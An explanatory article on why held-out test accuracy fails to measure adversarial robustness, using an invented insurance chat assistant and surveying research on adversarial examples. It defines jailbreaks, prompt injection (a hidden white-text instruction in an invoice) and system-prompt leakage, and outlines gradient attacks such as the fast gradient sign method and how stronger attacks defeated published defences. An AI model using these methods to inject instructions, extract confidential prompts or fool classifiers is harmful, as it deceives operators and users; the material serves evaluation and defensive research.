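# Held-out accuracy and adversarial robustness: what a test score misses and what attacking one's own system measures

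## What a held-out test asks and what an attacker asks

Held-out testing is the standard method for measuring how well a machine-learning system works. Developers set aside part of their data before training, then run the trained system on that part and report the share of correct answers, called held-out accuracy. Adversarial testing measures resistance to attack. A tester searches for inputs that make the system fail, and records how often the search succeeds and how much effort it takes. The tester may still find such inputs when held-out accuracy is high. This matters most where strangers can type whatever they like, as with the chat assistants on company websites.

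Official evaluators treat testing a system's capabilities and attacking it as separate jobs. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) deals mostly with capability tests and excludes red-teaming from its scope. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also separates the two in its ARIA programme. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, the programme's model testing checks whether a system performs as advertised, and its red-teaming probes adversarial or malicious use.

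### How a held-out test works

In an invented example, an insurer's website has a chat assistant that answers questions about cover, claims and deadlines. Staff collected several thousand real customer questions, wrote down the correct answer to each, and set aside 500 at random. The developers tuned the assistant on the rest without looking at the 500. When they had finished, they ran the assistant once on the 500 questions, and claims staff marked 470 of its answers correct, which gives a held-out accuracy of 94%.

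Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this division of the data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. Developers may do anything with the training data, because only the test data count. The division is needed because a system adapts to the examples it learns from, so its score on them overstates how well it will do on new ones. Choosing between versions can also inflate the score. If the insurer's team had tried ten versions on the 500 questions and kept the best, part of the winner's lead would have been luck with those questions. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, therefore reserve the word "test" for data that play no role in development.

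A score on 500 old questions predicts accuracy on future questions only under an assumption about where questions come from. The classical assumption is that training examples, test examples and future inputs are all drawn independently from one distribution, that is, from one source with fixed proportions. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, explain that this assumption matters because a model learns correlations and has no special means of telling which of them reflect causes. Suppose the insurer's assistant has learned that customers who mention hail nearly always mean damage to a car. This shortcut gives the owner of a broken greenhouse a wrong answer. But as long as hail questions keep arriving in the same mix, it causes errors about as often in use as it did in the test, and the test score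 remains a fair forecast.

The test estimates the system's expected risk, which is its average error over inputs drawn from a stated distribution. For the insurer, the distribution is the ordinary stream of customers' questions, and the estimate is 6%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the standard error of the score is the square root of s(1 − s)/n, where s is the share correct and n is the number of questions. With s = 0.94 and n = 500, the standard error is about 1.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, which gives 94% plus or minus about 2 points. Seventeen right answers out of 18 is also about 94%, but with so few questions, an exact calculation allows a true accuracy as low as about 73%.

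The margin of error depends on which accuracy is being estimated. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from "generalized accuracy" over the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy needs a wider interval because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. The insurer needs to know generalized accuracy, since it will never see those exact 500 questions again.

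Grouped data can make the margin too small. Several questions from one customer are not independent draws. Similarly, in the example of Baygin and colleagues, 600 stretches of brain recording from 30 people provide only 30 units of evidence about new people. When Miller allowed for grouping in DROP, a reading test with many questions on each passage, the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34 points. The insurer's margin of 2 points is right only if its 500 questions come from about 500 customers.

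Leakage is more damaging because it changes the score itself. A language model's training data may include the test questions, in which case the model can recall answers that it could not have worked out. In July 2026 NIST announced a programme that tests models on data developers cannot see. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the purpose is to reduce this contamination. Keeping the test data secret makes a held-out score a more reliable forecast of performance on ordinary inputs, but does not help predict performance on the unusual inputs a user might send.

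### How a chat assistant is put together

The insurer rents its language model from a developer and turns it into an insurance assistant mostly by giving it text. For every reply, software around the model assembles a document in several parts. The first part is the system prompt, which contains instructions from the operator, in this case the insurer. In it, the insurer sets the tone, lists the kinds of claim that the assistant must pass to a human, and tells the assistant to keep these instructions confidential. The software may then add passages from the policy handbook that a search program has picked because they match the customer's question, an arrangement engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. The conversation so far comes last, ending with the customer's newest message.

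All of this reaches the model as one text, which the model continues with a reply. When the customer writes again, the software rebuilds the text to include the earlier reply. Markers between the parts show who wrote what, and developers train their models to give the system prompt more weight than a user's message, but this learned habit can fail. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) attributes many weaknesses of such applications to data and instructions arriving through the same channel. It compares the flaw to SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which a visitor types part of a database command into a form and the database runs it.

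The insurer's confidential instructions are part of the model's input each time it writes, so any reply could contain them. Any text that gets into the document can also act as an instruction to the model, whether a customer typed it or it came in with an uploaded invoice.

The 500 test questions provide little evidence about either danger. Customers with a burst pipe do not ask for the assistant's instructions, so a random sample of their questions may well contain no such request. The test also consists of single questions, while a chat can run for many turns. Sculley and colleagues consider the same-distribution assumption "broken beyond repair" for generative AI, partly because each answer in a conversation depends on the ones before it. An attacker breaks the assumption even more thoroughly by choosing what to send. Someone who has noticed the shortcut about hail and wants a wrong answer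 from the insurer's assistant can ask about greenhouses every time.

### The vocabulary of attack

Robustness is the degree to which a system keeps working properly when someone picks its inputs to make it fail. When a system has a test set, researchers often measure robustness as robust accuracy, the share of test examples the system still answers correctly under a stated attack. If testers may reword each of the insurer's 500 questions without changing its meaning, and the assistant gets 350 right, its robust accuracy against that rewording is 70%. The corresponding theoretical quantity is adversarial risk, the average error when an attacker may replace each input with the allowed one that causes the largest error.

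A threat model defines what an attacker is allowed to do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For a deployed product, it should also set a budget for the attack. One threat model for the insurer is a customer who wants the wording of the system prompt, has never seen any of it, can only use the chat window, and gives up after 20 messages. Without a threat model, a claim of security is either impossible to refute or trivially false. For example, the claim that nobody can get the system prompt is false if an employee can read it on the server, but that shows nothing about the assistant.

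Three kinds of attack on language models need separate names, though one conversation may combine them:

- A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained or told it to refuse. The insurer's assistant declines to explain how to inflate a claim, so a user asks for a scene in a novel in which a character explains it.
- Prompt injection hides instructions in material that a model reads and so diverts it from its user's task. A repair shop sends a customer an invoice with a line in white type, addressed to the assistant, that calls for full payment. The customer uploads the invoice in good faith.
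- Prompt leakage is the disclosure to a user of the system prompt, or of confidential documents placed with it. A user persuades the insurer's assistant to list the claims that it must pass to a human.

Authors use these terms differently. NIST applies "prompt injection" to any attack that exploits the joining of untrusted text to a trusted prompt, including text that the user types. It calls the invoice case "indirect" and an attack that aims at leakage "prompt extraction".

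A static attack set is a fixed list of known attacks that a tester replays unchanged against each system. For example, the tester might copy 200 requests for a system prompt from a public collection. An adaptive attack changes in response to the target's defences and replies. If the assistant refuses to quote its instructions, the tester might ask for a summary instead. A multi-turn attack extends over several messages in one conversation.

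The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), which *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines as the fraction of attacks "judged successful". Suppose the insurer's testers pursue eight goals, make five attempts at each, and succeed in ten of the 40 attempts. The ASR per attempt is 25%. If the ten successes fall on six different goals, the ASR per goal is 75%. Both figures are correct, but readers need to know the unit to use either. The choice of judge, meaning the person, rule or model that decides whether an attack succeeded, can also change the ASR. For example, a rule that searches each reply for exact sentences from the system prompt will miss a faithful translation into French.

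Red-teaming means attacking a system on behalf of its owner or an evaluator to find its failures. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the practice to the war games of the Prussian army in the early 19th century and, in the United States, to simulations that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran for the government during the Cold War. Some members of a force played the enemy, and *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) explains that red stood for the Soviet Union. Computer security adopted the practice once many users began to share one machine. In 1974 the US Air Force published an analysis of the vulnerabilities of Multics, an early time-sharing system, and Karger and Schell revisited its lessons in *Thirty Years Later*. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed such exercises for AI. The term has widened with generative models. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical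 problem* (2024) notes that it increasingly covers provoking a model into undesired or incorrect responses, as well as testing its security. Conventional security red-teaming and the newer kind have not fully merged. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) cites a systematic review in which no paper reported a conventional cybersecurity red team exploiting an AI component.

### Two questions about one assistant

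The insurer's managers can now ask two questions about their assistant. How often is it right on inputs like these? Can someone deliberately make it break a rule, such as the rule to keep its system prompt confidential, and how much effort would that take?

They have a good estimate of accuracy, 94% give or take about 2 points. Testing on 2,000 held-out questions would halve that margin if the share correct stayed the same. But extra questions from ordinary customers would help very little with the question about rule-breaking. Carlini and colleagues give the extreme case of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. An evaluator who runs a million trials has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, and so can hardly tell this system from one that never fails. An attacker can search for the failure deliberately instead of relying on random trials.

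A held-out test produces a frequency with a margin of error, while an attack produces either a working method, along with the messages, hours or money it took, or a record of what particular people tried without success and for how long. Such a record has no margin of error of the usual kind, because the testers did not draw their attempts at random from everything an attacker might do. NIST warns that current evaluations may underestimate what people with "more time, resourcing, or luck" could find.

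## Why a small average error leaves room for an attacker

The insurer's two questions correspond to two formulas that differ in one step. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, set them side by side:

- Expected risk = E[L(x, y)]
- Adversarial risk = E[max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y)]

Here x is an input, such as a photograph stored as a list of numbers, and y is its correct label. The loss L measures how badly the system does on that input; in the simplest version, it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. E is the average over inputs and labels from the stated distribution. In the second formula, δ is the attacker's change to the input, and Δ is the set of changes the threat model allows. For images, researchers usually allow any change below a fixed size, small enough that the picture keeps its correct label. With the 0-or-1 loss,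 expected risk is the long-run share of wrong answers, and adversarial risk is one minus the robust accuracy against the strongest allowed attack.

Adversarial risk takes the maximum inside the average, so the attacker sees each input before choosing the worst change to it. Suppose customers ask the insurer's assistant 100 different questions, each with 20 possible wordings, and the assistant fails on exactly one wording of every question. A customer who picks a wording at random gets a wrong answer 5% of the time, but an attacker who knows the bad wordings gets a wrong answer every time. If the 100 failures instead covered every wording of five questions, the expected risk would still be 5%, but the adversarial risk would fall from 100% to 5%, because rewording the other 95 questions would never produce a wrong answer. Unlike expected risk, adversarial risk depends on how the failures are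 spread among the inputs as well as on their number.

An attacker is normally allowed to leave the input unchanged. Adversarial risk is therefore never lower than expected risk, as Głuch and Urbanke (2019) point out in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*. It can be anywhere from the expected risk up to 100%.

The two quantities must also be measured differently. A random sample is enough to estimate an average, but finding a maximum takes a search, which may miss it. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* that the average loss on held-out data is an unbiased estimate of expected risk, while the loss under any particular attack tends to understate adversarial risk, since a stronger attack might have found a worse change.

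### Failures that a random test does not reach

Suppose that a system fails on every input in one region of its possible inputs and on no others, and that ordinary use falls in that region with probability p. A test of n inputs drawn independently from ordinary use misses the region with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in 100,000, a test of 500 questions has a 99.5% chance of missing it. An attacker who can steer every input into the region makes the system fail every time. Making p smaller raises the expected test score but doesn't lower the attacker's success rate.

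In the limit, p is zero, and the region lies outside the support of the distribution, which is the set of inputs that ordinary use can produce. A test of unlimited size would then give a perfect score, and a low expected risk does not constrain what the system does in that region.

A clean test would limit failures under attack only if attackers chose their inputs much as customers do. If no input were more than ten times as likely to come from an attacker as from a customer, the failure rate under attack could be at most ten times the rate among customers. No such limit holds for an attacker who sends one carefully chosen message over and over, because that message can be far more than ten times as likely to come from the attacker. Testing a system on next year's customers, whose questions have drifted a little, therefore does not replace attacking it. Zhao (2026) remarks in *From Approximation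 to Emergence* that a robustness guarantee may need a threat model that natural drift in the data does not supply.

The support argument shows only that the test cannot rule out failures in the unsampled region. There may be no failures there, and if there are, an attacker may not be able to find them. The insurer's assistant, for example, might have none. To learn where failures lie when a very large test finds none, researchers needed a problem simple enough for them to know every correct answer.

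### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built such a problem. Each input is a list of 500 numbers, treated as a point in 500-dimensional space. Half of the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. A neural network has to tell which sphere a point belongs to. The spheres never touch, so a perfect rule exists. Głuch and Urbanke give one that puts the boundary at radius 1.15. It makes no mistakes, even when points are moved by any distance less than 0.15.

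Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points. They tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere, and it classified all 20 million correctly.

The attack started from a random point, took a small step in the direction that most increased the network's loss, and rescaled the point back onto its original sphere. It repeated this until the network made an error, up to 1,000 times. Every point it tried therefore had the same correct label as the starting point, and the random test could in principle have drawn it. The test's 20 million draws had missed the errors that the attack found.

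The errors were also close to typical points on the inner sphere. The mean distance from a random point to the nearest error that the attack found was 0.18. When the researchers drew 10,000 random points on the same sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart, about seven times that distance.

Two-dimensional slices through the space help explain how this is possible. The network's dividing line was close to ideal in a slice along random directions, but badly warped in slices along directions the attack had found. In one of those, the network misclassified the entire circle belonging to the outer sphere. In 500 dimensions, a random direction almost never lines up with one that warps the line.

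A simpler network in the same paper shows the mechanism more exactly. It squares 500 coordinates of the point, multiplies each square by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with 1. It classifies every point correctly if and only if all 500 weights lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on one million points, it too made no errors on 20 million test points, yet more than 300 of its weights were outside that range. On a random point, the effects of weights that are too high and too low cancel out. An attacker shifts the point towards coordinates with weights outside the range so that these effects no longer cancel out.

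With 50 million training points, this simpler network learned correct values for all its weights and made no errors. But when Gilmer and colleagues started the network from perfect weights and trained it further, the average loss fell while the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, and failures this rare hardly affect it.

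### Why the nearest error is so close

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that part of this follows from geometry, whatever the network. Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that a model gets wrong, and n the number of dimensions. The mean distance from a random point to the nearest error is then at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share of a bell curve into a number of standard deviations. For a model with 99% accuracy, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because 99% of a bell curve lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. In 500 dimensions the bound is 2.33/√500, or about 0.10. The proof fixes the formula only up to a constant factor, but it closely matched the distances that the researchers measured in simulations.

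A small error rate can leave a typical point close to an error because a high-dimensional sphere has nearly all of its surface near the equator. On a sphere of radius 1, the squares of the 500 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√500, or 0.045. Most points therefore have a height close to zero, whichever direction is taken as north. If the errors fill a polar cap that holds 1% of the surface, the cap has to reach down to a height of about 0.10, so it is only about 0.10 away from a typical point. By the isoperimetric inequality, a classical result in geometry, the same amount of error arranged in any other way is at least as close on average.

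Greater accuracy helps only slowly, as the same formula shows for 500 dimensions:

| Share of the inner sphere misclassified | Upper limit on mean distance to an error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 0.10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 0.17 |
| 1 in 10 million | about 0.23 |

Cutting the error rate by a factor of 100,000 roughly doubles the distance to the nearest error. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters, and wherever they could estimate the error rate, the distances were close to the limit. At the same error rate, no other arrangement of errors on this sphere would have put them much farther away.

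The result depends on two conditions. One is that the model makes some errors. The rule with its line at 1.15 makes none, so the bound does not apply to it, and on this problem a perfectly accurate model can also be robust. The other condition is that the data fill a high-dimensional sphere evenly, which natural data may not do. Gilmer and colleagues checked this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They constructed a region that contained 1% of the digits and lay at a mean distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at a mean distance of only 1.3. The geometry of the digits would have allowed errors about five times farther away, so geometry does not explain why they were so close.

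Later work extended this check to other image collections. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a way to estimate a dataset's concentration from samples. In a concentrated space, such as the sphere, any region that holds, say, 1% of the data lies close to almost all the rest. According to *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), those estimates implied that concentration explains only a small part of the vulnerability of existing image classifiers. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) produced tighter estimates and similarly concluded that concentration is probably not the main cause of vulnerability on the image benchmarks it covered.

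The geometry does apply to natural images once a tester adds random noise to them, because the distribution of the noise is known exactly. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, consider small colour photographs made up of 3,072 numbers each. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every number moves a photograph by about 5.5 in total. If a classifier with a flat boundary between classes gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, its nearest error is 0.23 from the original, more than 20 times closer than the noisy copies. Real networks do not have flat boundaries, but most that Ford and colleagues measured came close to this prediction. A random test can therefore reveal something about attacks by small changes if it includes noisy images as well as clean ones.

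### When accuracy rests on fragile clues

On the spheres, an attacker exploits errors that better training could remove. Tsipras and colleagues built data on which better accuracy makes a system easier to attack.

Each example in the data belongs to one of two classes, +1 or −1. It has one strong clue, a number that equals the correct class 95% of the time and the wrong class otherwise. It also has many weak clues, each a random number that leans slightly towards the correct class. Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean 0.03 from zero on the correct side. The sign of a single weak clue is right only 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained to get the best score will therefore rely on the weak clues.

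Now suppose an attacker can change every number by up to 0.06. This is much smaller than the weak clues' random variation, and it cannot turn a strong clue of +1 into −1. But the attacker can push all 10,000 weak clues in the same direction, which moves their mean from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side. The classifier that averages them is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

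Combining the clues more cleverly does not avoid the problem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the strong clue is right with probability p, any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most δ × p/(1 − p), where δ is an error rate, not a change to the input. With p = 0.95, the multiplier p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

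The 19% comes from counting cases. In 5% of ordinary examples, the strong clue is wrong and the weak clues are right. A classifier with 99% accuracy is wrong on only 1% of all examples, so even if all its errors fall among these conflicting cases, it follows the weak clues and gets the right answer in at least four-fifths of them. The attacker then reverses the weak clues in every example. In 95% of the attacked examples, the strong clue is right and the weak clues are wrong. These look exactly like ordinary conflicting cases from the other class, so the classifier follows the weak clues in at least four-fifths of them and gets those wrong. It is right in at most one-fifth of the 95%, which is 19% of all attacked examples. In the remaining 5%, both kinds of clue point the wrong way, and the classifier gets none right if all its ordinary errors were among the conflicting cases. If some of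 those errors were elsewhere, its highest possible accuracy under attack would be below 19%.

A classifier with 95% standard accuracy can also have 95% robust accuracy, but at 96% standard accuracy, its robust accuracy can be at most 76%. More training data would not raise this limit, because it comes from the data's distribution and applies even to a classifier built with perfect knowledge of that distribution.

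The limit depends on the size of the attack. The allowed change of 0.06 is as large as the gap between the two classes' mean values on a weak clue. If the attacker could change each number by only 0.01, the average of the weak clues would still be on the correct side about 98% of the time.

### Whether natural images force the same choice

The classes that Tsipras and colleagues use overlap. The strong clue is sometimes wrong and the weak clues can take any value, so an example of one class can look just like an example of the other. The most direct reply, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020), tested whether real images overlap in this way. In each of four standard image collections, the researchers measured the smallest distance between any two images with different labels, where distance means the largest difference in any single pixel value.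 In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it was 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, while attacks in experiments usually change each value by at most 0.031. The margin was narrowest in a collection of house numbers, where the distance was about three times the size of the usual attack after the researchers set aside three duplicate or very noisy images.

Yang and colleagues then proved that accuracy and robustness are compatible when classes are separated in this way. If any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can assign each new input to the class that contains the nearest possible member. An input that an attacker moves by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the classifier still labels it correctly. This classifier therefore has perfect accuracy and perfect robustness to changes smaller than r.

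This proof shows that a good classifier exists but gives no method for training one. Applying the rule requires knowing every possible member of each class, which is roughly what training is supposed to discover. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that they measured finite collections, and that rarer images might lie closer together. Tsipras and colleagues had allowed that a perfect and robust classifier might exist for a given benchmark, but they worried that networks would use fragile clues anyway because those clues raise the score.

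Work on more flexible classifiers also suggests that accuracy and robustness need not conflict. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) considers classifiers whose dividing line can take any shape. It proves that, under certain smoothness conditions, the most robust line against changes of size ε lies within a distance of order √ε from the most accurate line, or of order ε if the most accurate line is smooth enough. Robustness to small attacks therefore moves the line only a little. The paper also discusses Preetum Nakkiran's argument that robustness conflicts with simplicity, and that accuracy suffers only when the classifier is too simple to be both accurate and robust.

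Neither argument refutes the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues for the data it assumes. Its proof covers every classifier, so a more flexible one would do no better on those data, although Morris and colleagues describe the theorem as a result about linear classifiers. The theorem of Morris and colleagues does not apply to those data, because it requires data that vary continuously and the strong clue has only two values. The disagreement is about which kind of data occurs in practice, and Yang and colleagues have the better evidence about the standard image collections.

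In practice, robust image classifiers still tend to be less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 of them with ordinary networks of the same or similar design and found an average gap of between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, though two robust classifiers slightly beat their ordinary counterparts. The gap could reflect an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness, or training methods may not yet have found the classifiers Yang and colleagues proved to exist. Some evidence supports the second explanation. When Yang and colleagues added dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, to one method of robust training, standard accuracy on the house numbers rose from about 92% to 94% and robust accuracy from 54% to 62%. Tsipras and colleagues also found that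 training against attacks can improve standard accuracy when training data are scarce.

On the spheres, accuracy and robustness improve together, and a perfect classifier can be perfectly robust to small changes. On the data with strong and weak clues, they conflict once accuracy goes above 95%. Neither theorem therefore implies that higher accuracy always reduces robustness, and a held-out score alone is not enough to tell which situation a system is in.

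### From images to conversations

The formula for adversarial risk does not require small changes. Tsipras and colleagues note that the right set of allowed changes depends on the domain. Uesato and colleagues also define a worst-case risk that doesn't involve distance, as the largest loss on any input the distribution can produce. For a chat assistant, the threat model can allow any conversation within a budget, such as the 20 messages of the insurer's imagined attacker.

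The confidentiality rule makes the formula simpler. An image attack starts from a particular photograph with a particular correct label. Someone who wants the system prompt need not start from a customer's question, and the correct behaviour in every conversation is to keep the prompt secret. The expected risk of leakage is the average probability of disclosure over customers' ordinary conversations. The adversarial risk is the highest probability of disclosure that any strategy within the budget can achieve. This risk is a probability because language models usually choose their words partly at random. The attacker needs a strategy rather than a fixed script because they can adapt each message to the last reply.

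Twenty messages of 50 words each, using only 1,000 common words, can form 10³⁰⁰⁰ different conversations. Nearly all are nonsense, but the rest are still too many to check one by one.

The numbers from the two theorems do not apply to text, because the bound of 0.10 depends on distances on an evenly filled sphere and the limit of 19% depends on the exact mixture of strong and weak clues. Text has no agreed equivalent of a small change to a pixel. Adding the word "not" to a customer's question may reverse the right answer, while two requests for the system prompt can mean the same thing and have no words in common. The reassuring result of Yang and colleagues does not apply to text either, because it depends on a distance between classes. They warn that even for images, small changes to pixels cover only a small portion of possible attacks.

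The idea of a fragile clue may still be useful. The insurer's assistant relies on one when it takes a mention of hail to mean a damaged car. The theorem does not cover whether the assistant could drop this shortcut without losing accuracy, so that question needs an experiment.

The support argument still applies in full because it doesn't depend on a distance. The insurer's 500 questions may not have included any requests for the system prompt. The lower bound also still applies. If a tester's best strategy obtains the system prompt in three out of ten conversations over a long series of trials, the adversarial risk is at least about 30%, and a better strategy could show that it is higher.

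## Experiments on image classifiers and Go programs

Researchers found accurate classifiers that fail under attack several years before the work on spheres and fragile clues explained how this can happen. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues took images that neural networks classified correctly and used an optimisation program that reliably found small changes that produced a wrong label. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports that on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, people could not tell the altered images from the originals. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples.

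The same altered image often fooled several networks, even when they had different designs or were trained on different images, so a mistake in one network's training could not explain the errors. Goodfellow and colleagues compared these classifiers to a Potemkin village because they had excellent test scores and worked well on natural images, but failed on inputs that almost never occur in natural data.

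### How a gradient attack finds an altered image

The original search was slow. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a much faster attack, the fast gradient sign method, for an attacker who has a copy of the network:

1. Run the network on the photograph and calculate the loss for the correct label.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss. For each number in the photograph, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that number increased slightly. Training relies on the same kind of calculation, applied to the network's weights.
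3. Move every number by a small fixed amount, ε, in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Run the network on the altered photograph and check the label.

The altered image is x + ε · sign(∇L), where ∇L is the gradient from step 2 and "sign" keeps only whether each of its numbers is positive or negative. In one example, GoogLeNet, a leading ImageNet network of the time, changed its answer when ε was about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can store.

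Such small changes can have a large effect because they all move the network's output in the same direction. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose the network multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and that changing any one number by ε moves the total by one unit. The attack then moves the total by about 150,000 units. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move it by about 390 units. Real networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave similarly enough for the attack to work.

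Their results on handwritten digits support the argument. A network of a kind that misread only about 1% of unaltered test digits misread 89.4% of them after a single step that changed each pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white. Its average confidence was 97.6%. The changes were visible, but people could still read the digits. Training the network on digits with random noise of the same size hardly helped.

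A single step works well only if the gradient at the original photograph stays roughly accurate all the way to the altered one. Projected gradient descent, a stronger attack, takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each, like the attack on the spheres. If a pixel value moves further from the original than the threat model allows, the attack moves it back to that limit.

Attackers who cannot see inside a network can estimate the gradient from its outputs. Uesato and colleagues did this by making a small random change to all the pixels, making the opposite change, and comparing the two outputs. Averaging over many such pairs shows roughly which changes raise the loss.

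### Eighteen networks and one trend

ImageNet networks became much more accurate after 2012. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) investigated whether they had also become easier to attack. It compared 18 networks from seven design families, whose accuracy on photographs ranged from 41.5% to 82.7%.

Su and colleagues picked 1,000 photographs at random and, for each network, left out those it already misclassified. For each remaining photograph, they chose a wrong label at random and looked for the smallest change that would make the network give that label. The one-step attack succeeded less than 3% of the time. Attacks that took many steps succeeded nearly every time on all 18 networks, so success rates could not show which networks were more robust. The researchers therefore compared the size of the change each network required.

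They fitted a line to six networks that offered the best trade-offs between accuracy and robustness:

change needed ≈ 0.062 + 0.029 × ln(error rate)

The change is the largest alteration to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula gives a change of 0.038 for AlexNet, from 2012, which had an error rate of 43.1%, and 0.011 for NASNet, from 2017, which had an error rate of 17.3%. The researchers found the same trend when they repeated the comparison on 327 photographs that all 18 networks classified correctly. They ran this check in case the accurate networks had looked fragile only because they were tested on harder photographs, which weaker networks had got wrong.

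Su and colleagues concluded that higher accuracy generally reduces robustness, but their data support a narrower claim. Six networks are a small sample, and the researchers selected them because no other network did better on both measures. One of the remaining 12, a small network with 59.1% accuracy, was among both the least accurate and the easiest to fool. Within three of the design families, deeper networks were usually more accurate and took slightly larger changes to fool. The formula also cannot hold at higher accuracy, because it predicts that a network with about 88% accuracy would fail with no change to the image.

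Later work has not settled whether the trend holds for ordinary networks in general. Bunzel compared robust classifiers with ordinary ones, which are trained differently, so the comparison did not test the trend that Su and colleagues reported. Accuracy and robustness sometimes improve together. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on a mixture of clean and attacked images, its error on unaltered test digits fell from 0.94% to 0.84%. In a larger network, the same training cut the error under the one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Su and colleagues' firmer finding is that attackers could fool all 18 networks almost every time, whatever their accuracy.

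Su and colleagues also tried each network's altered images on the other 17. Images made with VGG networks, which have an older and simpler design, fooled many of the others. Most other images worked well only on networks of the same family. *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016) similarly found that adversarial examples carried over between ImageNet networks less often than earlier work on handwritten digits had suggested. A tester who borrows images made for a different network may therefore be using a weak attack.

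### Why robust accuracy is an upper limit

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on the true value, and may be far above it, because a stronger attack may find failures that a weaker one missed.

Uesato and colleagues showed how far by testing five published defences again with stronger attacks:

| Defence | Images | Earlier attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust each image to look more typical | CIFAR-10 | 75% | about 10% |
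| Clean each image with a second network | ImageNet | 75% | 0% |
| Resize and pad each image at random | ImageNet | 36% | about 1% |
| Compress each image as a JPEG file | ImageNet | 15% | 0% |
| Train the network on attacked images | CIFAR-10 | 47% | no further drop |

The second network in the table had won a competition in which it faced more than 100 attacks, all designed without knowledge of it. Its inventors had also tested it themselves, but they used only the original classifier to make the altered images, which they then passed through the cleaning network. Uesato and colleagues instead calculated the gradient through both networks together. Accuracy fell from 75% to zero, although the defence had not changed.

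Only adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, remained effective. Attacking that network without gradients exposed failures on just 0.2% of images beyond those the gradient attack had found. This suggests, but does not prove, that the gradient attack was close to the strongest possible. However, Uesato and colleagues cite evidence that training against a one-step attack can leave a network with misleading gradients, so that the attack fails even though adversarial examples remain. The 17.9% error that Goodfellow and colleagues measured with a one-step attack may therefore be too low.

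The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues recommends checks that can catch such mistakes. It advises evaluators to design an attack for the particular defence and to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. An attack with many small steps should do at least as well as one with a single large step, and allowing larger changes to the image should not make an attack less successful. If the classifier still gets many images right when an attack may change them without limit, the attack is faulty.

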